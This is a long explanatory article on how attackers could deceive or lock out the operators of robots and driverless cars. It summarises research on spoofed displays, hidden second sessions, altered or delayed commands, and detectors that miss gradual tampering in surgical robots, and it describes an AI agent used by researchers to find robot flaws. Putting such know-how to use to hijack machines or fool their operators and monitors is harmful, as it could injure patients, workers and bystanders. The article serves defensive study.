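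Senator Markey objects partly to the use of overseas remote staff. His office argues that they add delay and that a foreign driving licence is no substitute for a US one. The additional 100 milliseconds makes little difference when a car is already waiting for advice. Local knowledge is a more serious concern because traffic rules differ between countries, although Waymo trains its overseas staff in local road rules. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for legislation on the location, qualifications and delays of remote staff, with reporting requirements. The reporting requirements would do the most to show how often remote staff give wrong answers.

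Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of driverless cars for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. The Austin case supports him. The software had stopped correctly and a person then gave it a wrong answer, so an assessment of the software alone would have missed the problem.

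### Mistakes that never reach an agent

Remote staff can answer only the questions the software sends, and it sends none when it misjudges a scene without registering doubt. Some events also happen too fast for remote staff to intervene. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a pupil who had crossed quickly between queueing cars, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The pupil reported minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, but could not have prevented the collision.

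The January answer was one incident in a longer series. The Austin school district documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo completed a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. Nobody has published how many of the violations involved a remote agent's answer.

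On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The company had earlier told CBS News that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure. Waymo's statement to CBS gave no rate that would show which comparison is right.

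Koopman also explains that so many of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, which allowed people outside Waymo to find violations. In November 2025, the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were on the road. Waymo refused, although stopping would have protected the children without anyone having to notice a mistake within seconds.

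## What happens when an attacker deceives or shuts out the operator?

The remote agent in the Austin school bus case gave a wrong answer, but nobody had tampered with the question or the reply. An operator can act as a safety function only if the display is accurate and the machine responds to the controls, and an attacker can undermine either condition.

An attacker could deceive or shut out the operator at the hospital desk in five ways. The attacker could show the operator a recording of an empty corridor while a patient stands in front of the robot. They could change a "wait" command to "continue" as it crosses the network, or delay a "continue" command so that it arrives after someone has stepped out. A hidden second operator could steer the robot while the first operator's screen shows nothing unusual. Finally, the attacker could block the message from the red stop button.

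### Three flaws in the Vision 60

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that people can control through a mobile app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) describes three flaws that Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found in version 5.5.0 of the app and its link to the robot.

The robot's control functions required no login. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi network could watch the cameras, make the robot walk, manage its sensors and issue its stop and emergency-stop commands. They could halt the robot on a staircase, for example. The notice also lists a "Play" command, but doesn't explain whether it would restart a robot after its operator had pressed the emergency stop.

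A second flaw allowed someone with a modified copy of the app to join a session in progress. The intruder could watch the video and send some commands without disconnecting the real operator, who would have no sign that anyone else was there. If the robot turned unexpectedly, the operator would probably suspect a fault or a slip of the thumb.

The link also had no cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network could intercept and change messages in both directions. The attacker could disconnect the operator's controller and prevent the operator from regaining control. This is the worst of the three for safety, because an operator who sees the danger can do nothing about it.

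INCIBE rated the flaws 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) shows no separate American assessment of the lockout flaw. INCIBE left the scoring system's optional field for human safety undefined, so the scores measure control over the robot and its data more than the chance of an injury. The notice doesn't describe a trial in which the researchers took control of a moving robot from its operator.

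Sources differ on whether a fix exists, perhaps because the official vulnerability records, which INCIBE also wrote, tag their link to the notice as "patch". But the notice offers no patch, and the records state that no solution has been reported. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026), a copy of the hidden-session record that includes a change from 24 October, still lists no reported solution. Ghost Robotics may have corrected the app without telling INCIBE, but an owner shouldn't assume so. The American cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation when the flaws were disclosed.

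Until a fix appears, owners have to keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi. That may not be enough for older robots. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) lists a separate flaw in earlier Vision 60 firmware, with a severity of 9.8, and notes that people can also connect to the robot over the mobile network.

### An arm that appeared to be switched off

A false display can be dangerous even if the stop button works. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues showed this in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), using an ABB IRB140, a factory arm that works inside a cage. Its operator carries a teach pendant, a tablet with a joystick and an emergency stop. In manual mode, the arm moves only while the operator holds down a switch on the pendant. In automatic mode, it runs a stored program by itself.

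After breaking into the controller, the researchers changed the text on the pendant so that it showed manual mode with the motors off when the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An attacker could create this mode confusion on purpose, and a worker who trusted the display could walk up to an arm that the attacker was about to start.

The pendant accepted the altered software because it didn't check who had written it. The emergency stop still had its own electrical connection, but Quarta and colleagues point out that a deceived operator would react too slowly to a sudden movement. They tested the display but didn't test how a person beside the arm would react. ABB patched or mitigated all the vulnerabilities they reported.

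On this model, a worker could also check the mode by looking at the keyed switch used to select it. The switch was on the controller cabinet, and its position didn't depend on the pendant's software. ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works beside people without a cage, used software to select the mode instead. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but based on its code, they thought an attacker could change the actual mode as well as the displayed one.

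In *Breaking the Laws of Robotics*, his slides for a hackers' conference, Quarta (2017) states that the teach pendant is not part of the safety system. Workers nevertheless use it to decide whether they can approach the arm. Quarta and colleagues recommend requiring the operator to use a switch, wired directly to the controller, before any critical change of state.

### Late and altered commands in surgery

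The Raven II is a research robot with two surgical arms that a person controls over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked that connection while engineering students moved three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified surgical training exercise. Twenty people took part overall, though some tests had far fewer participants.

In one test, the researchers added random delays to both the commands and the robot's feedback. The averages below come from the times they published for three people.

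| Delay added to each message | Average time for the task | Fastest and slowest person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 seconds | 33 and 65 seconds |
| About 100 milliseconds | 112 seconds | 100 and 137 seconds |
| 0–200 milliseconds | 161 seconds | 72 and 292 seconds |
| 100–500 milliseconds | 288 seconds | 154 and 361 seconds |
| 400–600 milliseconds | 376 seconds | 248 and 620 seconds |
| 100–250 milliseconds | 387 seconds | 87 and 555 seconds |
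| 300–700 milliseconds | 535 seconds | 229 and 745 seconds |

Bonaci and colleagues write that delay made the task take five times as long on average, but these figures work out to 6.7 times. Three people are too few to rank the delays by how much they slowed the task, especially since one person took 87 seconds and another 555 under the same conditions. Still, each person took longer with every delay than without one. A surgeon would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack, since busy networks also cause delays.

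People coped better with altered commands. Four of the five participants seemed to notice the attack, and all five finished the task. They adjusted within about 1.5 seconds, even when the attack completely inverted the arms' movements. But random combinations of changes made people drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop. Small changes in position were the hardest to notice. The participants knew an attack might come, whereas a surgeon in an ordinary operation would not be looking for one.

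Because the robot accepted valid commands from any source, the researchers could also take it over completely, and it then ignored the surgeon. They could also interrupt the operation by triggering the software emergency stop, which protects the patient in an accident. A single command for an excessive movement triggered the stop, and repeating the command kept anyone from restarting the robot.

Encrypting the commands and checking their sender would prevent most of these attacks, and required about 3 megabytes of extra memory in the team's test. It would not prevent delays, because an attacker can hold back a message without reading or changing it. Bonaci and colleagues also warn that false video or touch feedback could lead a surgeon to injure a patient with a valid command, but they report no experiment with falsified feedback.

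### Jumps too fast for a surgeon to stop

Protecting the network doesn't help once an attacker is inside the robot's control computer. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) assumed such a break-in and tested its possible effects on a Raven II surgical robot. Their malicious program waited until the operator pressed the foot pedal that released the brakes, then altered the motor commands after the robot's software had checked them. The arms could jump several millimetres within a few milliseconds, far too fast for a surgeon to respond.

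The team built a detector that predicts where a command would move the arm and can block the command before it reaches the motors. On surgeons' advice, they aimed to catch jumps of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds. They compared the detector with the Raven's existing checks in 3,286 simulated runs and repeated representative cases on the physical robot.

| Type of attack | Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
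|---|---|---|---|
| False surgeon's commands | Raven's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| False surgeon's commands | Predictive model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Altered motor commands | Raven's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |
| Altered motor commands | Predictive model | 99.8% | 11.8% |

The model detected more attacks than the Raven's own checks and detected them earlier, because those checks often reacted only after the arm had moved. But it also raised more false alarms, each of which could stop an operation unnecessarily.

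In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) studied a different deception, in which the attacker falsifies the position the robot reports. They added artificial errors to recordings from a real Raven II. Their detector could detect a sudden false jump of 0.14 millimetres at the instrument's tip, but it could detect a gradually growing error only once the error reached 1.3 millimetres, more than the 1 millimetre they consider clinically acceptable.

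These figures come from a lenient test, which the detector passed if it scored a tampered stretch of data higher than a clean one in 90% of pairs. In an operating theatre, it would have to classify each stretch on its own, 15,850 times an hour, so wrongly flagging 1% of clean stretches would produce about 158 false alarms an hour. When the researchers limited false alarms, they found no size of error that the detector could reliably catch, whether the error was sudden, gradual or random.

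A false position reading matters even more when software steers the arm. The controller may correct for an error that doesn't exist, moving the instrument out of position with no surgeon watching. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had only recordings of human-controlled movements.

### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known real case of a false display. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop during an attack. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms both received these old values, so the alarms offered no independent protection.

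The centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 centrifuges would lose about two a week, and engineers could easily mistake a few extra failures for normal wear.

### Attack, fault or operator's mistake?

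Alemzadeh and colleagues argue that an attacker may prefer causing damage that looks accidental over disabling the robot. If staff believe a fault caused the damage, they will repair the robot and return it to service while the attacker still has access. They may even help the attacker by restarting it. In the attack on the ABB pendant, for example, the false display took effect at the next restart.

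Mistaking a fault for an attack can also be dangerous, because staff may respond by disconnecting the hospital robot, which disables the red stop button. Whether the cause is a fault or an attack, it makes sense for staff to first get people clear and then stop the robot while standing beside it, without relying on the suspect computer. They should then save the logs before restarting anything.

An investigator who sees only a valid command under the operator's name may blame the operator. Bonaci and colleagues discuss this risk for surgeons. If a court decided that a surgeon should have noticed false touch feedback, the malpractice case against the surgeon could be stronger. The operator needs evidence of what the console displayed and which commands it sent.

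For the hospital robot, the following records could help to separate the explanations.

| What the operator notices | Possible accident | Possible attack | Useful independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot moves without a command | Software fault or a slip of the hand | Altered command or hidden second operator | Button presses logged at the desk, compared with the commands and senders logged by the robot |
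| The screen shows an empty corridor after a collision | Frozen video | Replayed recording | A corridor camera on a separate system |
| The robot responds late | Busy network | Deliberate delay | Sending and arrival times from synchronised clocks, and delays in other traffic |
| The stop button has no effect | Broken button or lost connection | Blocked message | Logs from the desk, the network equipment and the robot |
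| The reported position is wrong | Worn or badly calibrated sensor | Falsified reading | A second sensor with its own wiring and recorder |

An intruder who controls the robot's computer may be able to rewrite its log. Copies therefore need to go to a separate machine as events happen, and a digital signature should make later changes visible. Even a complete log does not show intent, because an unexpected second session could belong to an attacker or to a colleague who forgot to log out.

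Comparing commands with movements will not reveal every attack either. If an attacker alters the requested position before the controller receives it, a well-built robot will follow the false request accurately. Zhang and colleagues found that their comparison detected tampering with the motor force at 0.53 millimetres, but tampering with the requested position only at 2.85 millimetres. An investigator would need a record from the surgeon's console to expose the false request.

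Adding a second sensor raises a similar difficulty, because sensors can disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. During six hours under a 500-gram load, with no attack, one joint of the Raven II drifted 0.8 degrees from an external sensor's reading because its cable had stretched. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the drift with the positions of two other motors that share the cable path. If the joint's error grows but the other motors show no matching change, a stretched cable is unlikely to be the cause. This slower check worked for deviations as small as 0.65 millimetres, but an attacker could evade it by falsifying both readings consistently. The attacker would need to know the relationship between the readings only to within about 10%, and could estimate it from public data.

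Other proposals aim to detect the attacker on the communication link. *To Make a Robot Secure* recommends an alarm when two streams of commands reach the robot, which could detect the hidden session on the Vision 60. *Detection and Mitigation of False Data Injection Attacks for Secure Interactive Networked Control Systems* proposes sending data over two channels in each direction and comparing the robot's position with that of a model to choose which channel to trust. Two channels through the same hijacked router would give little protection. Medical Design Briefs' *Engineers Reveal Surgical Robot Security Flaws* mentions "operator signatures" as a possible way to recognise the genuine operator. Such a system would have to allow for a surgeon getting tired or a colleague taking over partway through the operation.

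### Warnings and logins that people work around

Operators can come to ignore an attack alarm, as they did the Therac-25's malfunction messages. Suppose the hospital desk shows "New device connected" whenever a nurse's tablet rejoins the Wi-Fi, 20 times a day. After a year of 7,300 harmless warnings, the operator will probably also close one caused by an intruder. An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose until someone turned the detector off.

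The desk could instead show at all times who is connected and who can move the robot, without requiring a click. It could raise the alarm only when someone other than the current operator sends a movement command. The robot should reject that command automatically, since the operator may not read the alarm in time.

Logins can also fail to keep attackers out. The ABB controller in Quarta and colleagues' study had an optional login system, with a default user account that needed no password and could not be removed. Owners could reduce that account's rights, but the manual warned that they might lock themselves out and did not fully explain the danger of leaving the rights in place, so a cautious owner could easily have left them unchanged. ABB told the researchers that the login system was meant more to prevent mistakes than to stop attackers.

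Shared accounts also make an incident harder to investigate. If all staff log in to the hospital desk as "operator", the log will show that "operator" sent the robot forward, and an investigator won't know whether that was the person at the desk, a colleague or an intruder.

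## How common are these weaknesses, and how much injury have they caused?

Nobody knows how many attacks on robots there have been, partly because an attack can be mistaken for a fault or an operator's error. Most published figures are counts of flaws, but a flaw may go unused for years, and even an attack may injure no one. Some figures combine attacks and flaws. In 2026, VicOne announced that it had tracked "more than 20 public Physical AI security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months. That total doesn't show how many robots, if any, intruders had hijacked.

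### Thirty-eight flaws in three household machines

In 2017, the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) compares those results with a newer study of consumer robots. IOActive contributed to both studies, so the comparison isn't independent.

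The newer study, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), used an AI agent called CAI, in which a language model plans and runs security tests. The researchers gave it access to each robot and the product's name, but no technical documents. The agent looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, wrote programs to exploit what it found. People guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud service, so the paper's word "autonomously" is too strong. The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws high or critical.

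| Robot | Flaws | Most serious physical possibility | How far the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | A stranger commands every connected mower | Confirmed that it could send commands to any of them, but reported no movement |
| Hypershell exoskeleton, which helps its wearer walk | 12 | A person nearby changes how the motors push the wearer's legs | Found motor commands in the phone app's code, but did not confirm a suspected error that could reverse a motor setting |
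| HOBOT window cleaner, which clings to glass by suction | 17 | A person nearby switches off the suction | Ran 16 commands, including motor control, but reported no test of a fall |

The lawnmower had a maintenance service that required no login. Inside the mower, the agent found a password that every Hookii mower used to reach the company's message server. That server still had its default administrator account, which let the team see 267 connected mowers. As with the Shark vacuums, giving each machine its own credentials would have limited the damage, but the administrator account needed a separate fix.

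IOActive's article says all 177 of the exoskeleton's commands can be executed from up to 70 metres away, which goes further than the paper does. In the paper, the team took the list of commands from the app's code and the 70-metre range from a data sheet for the window cleaner's radio.

The 2017 tests found about four flaws per robot and the 2026 tests about 13. These figures are not a reliable measure of how robot security changed, because an AI agent can test more connections in the same time and researchers have to decide what counts as one flaw. A missing login, for example, could count as one flaw or as a separate flaw for each function it exposes. The 38 flaws include two that nobody confirmed with a working attack and one that appeared only once. Both sets of tests found some of the same types of flaw, such as missing logins and updates that the robot accepts without checking who made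 them.

### How much expertise an attacker now needs

The agent needed about seven hours for the three robots, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours without it. That is a smaller change than they suggest when they argue that anyone with a good AI tool can now do work that once took specialists months. They describe their timings as approximate and uncontrolled. A separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

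The study didn't test beginners either. Its team included Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, who had both broken into Unitree robots before. The study is good evidence that AI saves experts time, but weaker evidence that it can replace their expertise. Still, many of the flaws were so basic that a beginner could probably exploit them once a tool had pointed them out. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it develops CAI and a defensive product that the paper says should use more AI.

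Another investigation took much longer, about ten months. It began by chance when Patrick Forck's in-car remote connected to someone else's trailer. Forck and Jeremy McCarthy used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the phone app for Elecbrakes trailer brakes and found that anyone within Bluetooth range could apply the brakes at almost any force, according to TechRadar's *Bluetooth flaw in Elecbrakes trailer controllers lets nearby attackers trigger brakes*.

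Criminals also use AI agents. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google found a system that could compare software before and after a security update, work out what the update fixed, and attack machines that had not installed it. Google's finding involved no robots, and the system's operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but a robot whose owner postpones updates would be exposed to the same method.

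Manufacturers' responses to researchers vary. In 2017, four of six companies answered IOActive. Two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. In 2026, Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The paper reports no reply from Hookii or HOBOT. IOActive concludes that manufacturers' relations with researchers have not materially improved. However, Elecbrakes cooperated and corrected its two current controllers, and Unitree and SharkNinja changed their cloud services after researchers' reports.

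### What the larger databases add

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hackers' conference, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 records of all kinds | 79.1% |
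| Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot records | 49.8% |
| Could have serious physical safety effects, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 robot records | 31.8% |

More than three quarters of the records behind the 79.1% concern something other than robots, so the figure does not describe robots specifically. Of the robot flaws, 49.8% have a confirmed fix, but some of the others may also have been fixed, since a company can fix a flaw without announcing it. That share is still discouragingly low compared with AI software, where 90% of records have a confirmed fix, even if poorer record-keeping explains some of the gap. VicOne, which sells robot security, helped to build the database. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community itself as vendor-neutral.

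Totals also depend on which flaws are counted. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), which describes an earlier collection, defines a vulnerability as a mistake that an attacker can use directly to gain access. The collection also includes lesser weaknesses, so its total would be smaller if it counted only vulnerabilities.

The assessments of humanoid robots published in 2025 add more detail about one manufacturer, Unitree, than information about others. In *The cybersecurity of a humanoid robot*, Mayoral-Vilches found that the Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to servers in China every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite this work as evidence that new humanoids have the same built-in passwords, unencrypted data and unsigned software as older consumer robots. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* lists another Unitree humanoid, the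 R1, among the models affected by the 2025 flaw in the company's Bluetooth set-up.

A count of flaws is also a poor measure of how many machines are exposed. Unitree has shipped more than 37,000 four-legged and humanoid robots, according to Activant Capital. A database records a flaw in their shared software once, just as it records a flaw in a prototype that exists in two laboratories.

### What a list of flaws cannot show

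Researchers tend to examine robots they can afford, take apart and publish about, which may be why so much of the evidence concerns Unitree. If a manufacturer has no listed flaws, its products may be secure, or nobody may have examined them. Some known flaws are also missing from the official catalogue. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request catalogue numbers for the 38 flaws they found, arguing that the system does little to get products fixed.

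*CPExploiter*, by Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues, reviewed studies of network attacks on robotic vehicles, mainly drones. In 76.3% of those studies, the researchers found and validated a software flaw but did not test its physical effects.

Flaw counts can also be a poor guide to attacks, as figures from water utilities show. In a study by the security company Securin, the manufacturer Advantech had the most critical vulnerabilities, but CISA listed none of them as exploited. Unitronics had only two relevant warnings, yet attackers took over at least 75 of its controllers in late 2023 and early 2024, mostly through default or missing passwords. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* also reports that Securin found 20 exploited flaws missing from CISA's list.

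Open Robotics, which maintains widely used robot software, has had 34 catalogued flaws since 2020. According to *openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, working attack methods are public for 22 of them, but none is on CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited. This suggests that attackers have shown little interest in them, though the list may have missed some attacks.

### Why a high severity score doesn't mean a high risk of injury

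Most of the severity ratings in these studies use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. CVSS was designed for computers in general and measures damage to information and services. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it, the basic score is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + E

where C is the loss of confidentiality, I the loss of integrity (whether data and commands are still correct) and A the loss of availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a limited one and 0.56 for a serious one. E is the ease of attack, which is 3.887 for a flaw that anyone can use over a network without a login, special conditions or help from the user. If the attacker also has to be nearby, E falls to 2.835. The system rounds the result up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

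Suppose the hospital robot has two flaws. The first lets anyone on the internet read its delivery records. This is a serious loss of confidentiality only, so its CVSS score is 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5, which is rated "high". The second lets anyone within Bluetooth range shorten the distance at which the laser scanner stops the motors. This is a serious loss of integrity, and its score is 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.43, rounded up to 6.5, which is rated only "medium". A technician who fixed the flaw with the highest score first would therefore secure the delivery records before fixing the flaw that could injure patients.

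A very high score can overstate the risk of injury. The Universal Robots flaw CVE-2026-8153 scored 9.8, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*. The formula gives 9.8 to any flaw that combines the easiest form of attack with serious losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, whether it is in a robot arm or a web server. The score doesn't reflect the arm's separate limits on speed and force. Universal Robots released a fix, and CISA had received no reports of exploitation when the flaw became public.

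CVSS version 4.0 has an optional human-safety field, which INCIBE left blank for the Vision 60. In 2018, Alias Robotics proposed a separate Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), with help from IOActive. According to Alias Robotics, the factors RVSS assesses include the robot's safety and a flaw's downstream implications. IOActive also lists the robot's surroundings. Under such a system, the scanner flaw could score higher than the leaked delivery records.

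RVSS suits robots better because it considers how badly someone could be hurt, but someone still has to estimate that. A window-cleaning robot that loses suction above a flower bed is less dangerous than one that loses it above a busy pavement, and the person scoring the flaw may not know where owners use the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues scored their 38 flaws themselves using CVSS 3.1, so their "critical" ratings are not estimates of how badly someone could be hurt.

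### The attacks on record

One of the few attacks known to have injured people through a moving machine involved ordinary trams in Łódź, Poland. In January 2008, a 14-year-old boy adapted a television remote control to switch the points on the city's tracks. According to press reports at the time, which cited police, four trams derailed and 12 people were injured. The points could be switched without any check on who had sent the signal, the same kind of flaw that researchers later found in the exoskeleton and the window cleaner.

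In May 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities. Australia's ABC News reported that they shouted racist abuse through one vacuum in a Minnesota home and used another to chase a dog in Los Angeles, but it reported no injuries. Ecovacs said the intruders had tried passwords stolen from other services. Separately, Giese and Luedtke showed at DEF CON that year that someone could hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones. Their demonstration counts as evidence of a flaw, not as another attack.

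The owners knew about those break-ins because the intruders made noise. An intruder who only watched through the camera might never have been reported.

Attackers have disrupted other physical equipment on a much larger scale. In July 2026, more than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days, and similar incidents occurred in at least 12 states, according to TechRadar. The incidents involved industrial controllers without learned models, but they show that some attackers will interfere with machinery when they can reach it easily.

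There is no well-documented case of an attacker injuring someone by hijacking a robot that a learned model controls. Researchers have made Unitree robots throw punches, but only as demonstrations. IOActive's 2018 ransomware for SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots, which disabled a robot so that an attacker could demand payment, was also a demonstration.

### Injuries without an attacker

The record of accidents is much longer. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), by Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, covers 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US medical regulator received between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Deaths and injuries together came to about 83 per 100,000 operations.

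Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7% of the reports. Instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%, and 2.6% described problems with the video or images, which are part of the surgeon's interface. Surgeons controlled these robots directly, so the figures don't measure the safety of AI. They also don't show whether robotic surgery is more dangerous than ordinary surgery, because patients can be injured or die in any operation, and a report doesn't prove that the robot was to blame.

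Hospitals may fail to report injuries, and some reports contain too little detail to establish the cause. A surgeon whose instrument jumps would probably report a malfunction even if an intruder had sent the command. The study therefore can't rule out that some of the 1,391 injuries involved an attack, although nothing suggests that any did.

Industrial robots have killed people in accidents that involved no attacker. IOActive cites a worker who died when a robot restarted at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama, and argues that someone could cause such a restart on purpose. That warning is reasonable, but the death should be counted as an accident, as should the Therac-25 overdoses.

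### What the small injury record means

These totals count different things in different machines, so ratios between them, such as the number of flaws per injury, would be meaningless.

| Figure | What one unit represents | What can distort the total |
|---|---|---|
| 38 flaws | A weakness in one product, however many copies exist | Choice of products and how researchers divide up related weaknesses |
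| 267 lawnmowers | A machine connected to the company's server | Whether it was online when researchers looked |
| Ecovacs hijackings in 2024 | A household that noticed an intruder | Silent intrusions and owners who told nobody |
| 1,391 surgical injuries | An injury report sent to a regulator | Missing reports and uncertain causes |

The record can be read as showing that the risk of deliberate injury is low. Researchers have been publishing serious robot flaws since at least 2017, but attackers seem to have made little use of them. Hurting a stranger with a robot earns no money, and an attacker may need to be within radio range. Speed limits and scanners can also stop a hijacked machine before it reaches anyone. RAND, the American research institute, expects the benefits of robots to outweigh their risks in most contexts and says existing security practices could reduce those risks if people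 applied them properly.

The other reading is that we can't learn much from the record because there have been too few robots, too little investigation and too little interest from attackers. RAND also warns that a software update could one day be enough to make millions of robots serve an AI-enabled adversary.

A clean injury record proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If each robot has a probability p of injuring someone through an attack in a year, the chance of no injuries among n robots is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 3/n. If all 37,000 Unitree robots ran for a year without such an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3/37,000, or about 8 injuries a year for every 100,000 robots. At that rate, 10 million robots would cause about 800 injuries a year.

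Even this assumes that someone would recognise every attack and that attackers won't change their behaviour. The record supports the view that accidents have so far hurt far more people than attacks on robots have, but it isn't enough to forecast injuries when there are many more robots, particularly if one stolen password can give access to hundreds of them. Better figures would require manufacturers to publish how many hours their robots operate near people, and accident investigators to check for tampering before they record a malfunction.

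## When do safety and security requirements support or contradict each other?

A signature check on new software makes a robot harder to hijack without making it more dangerous. But some other security measures create new hazards, and some safety measures give attackers a new way to interfere. Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou described four possible relations between safety and security requirements in 2010, and Kriaa and colleagues discussed them in 2015. The definitions below follow *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021).

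| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Meeting one requirement depends on meeting the other | The hospital robot's scanner protects patients only if strangers can't shorten its stopping distance |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | The limit on the Jeep's parking assistant guarded against malfunctions and, for a time, intruders |
| Conflict, or antagonism | A measure for one works against the other | A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire |
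| Independence | Neither affects the other | Padding the robot's corners and encrypting its delivery records |

Researchers have mostly studied how safety and security conflict. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that few of them analyse how the two can help each other. The literature is therefore a poor guide to how often they conflict.

Under Kolb and colleagues' strict definition, two unwanted events conflict over a condition if the condition always causes at least one of them. Their example of a locked door doesn't quite fit, because a locked door hurts nobody unless there is a fire. Whether to lock it depends on how likely and how harmful fires and burglaries are. If a fire has probability f and causes harm F when the door is locked, and a burglary has probability b and causes harm B when it is unlocked, locking is better when bB is greater than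 fF. A door that opens freely from the inside but needs a key from the outside avoids the choice, as long as the dangerous person is outside.

The relation between two measures can also change with circumstances. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) reports that the same events interacted very differently across the scenarios in its case study.

### The door that kept the captain out

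After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required cockpit doors that resist gunfire and forced entry. A US team that included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants judged the safety risk added by the doors to be small compared with the danger of intruders, according to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigation report on Germanwings flight 9525.

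The crew could open the cockpit door on the flight's Airbus A320 from outside if a pilot collapsed alone inside. They entered an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot could stop a hijacker who had stolen the code from entering by using a switch that kept the door locked and disabled the keypad for five minutes.

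On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. About half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain had left, someone used the keypad to request entry. The co-pilot did not respond to the request, calls from the cabin and air traffic controllers, or knocking. The cockpit recorder then picked up what sounded like violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

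BEA's timeline lists the one-second buzz of a normal request but no 15-second emergency signal. Even the emergency code could not have opened the door while the co-pilot kept it locked.

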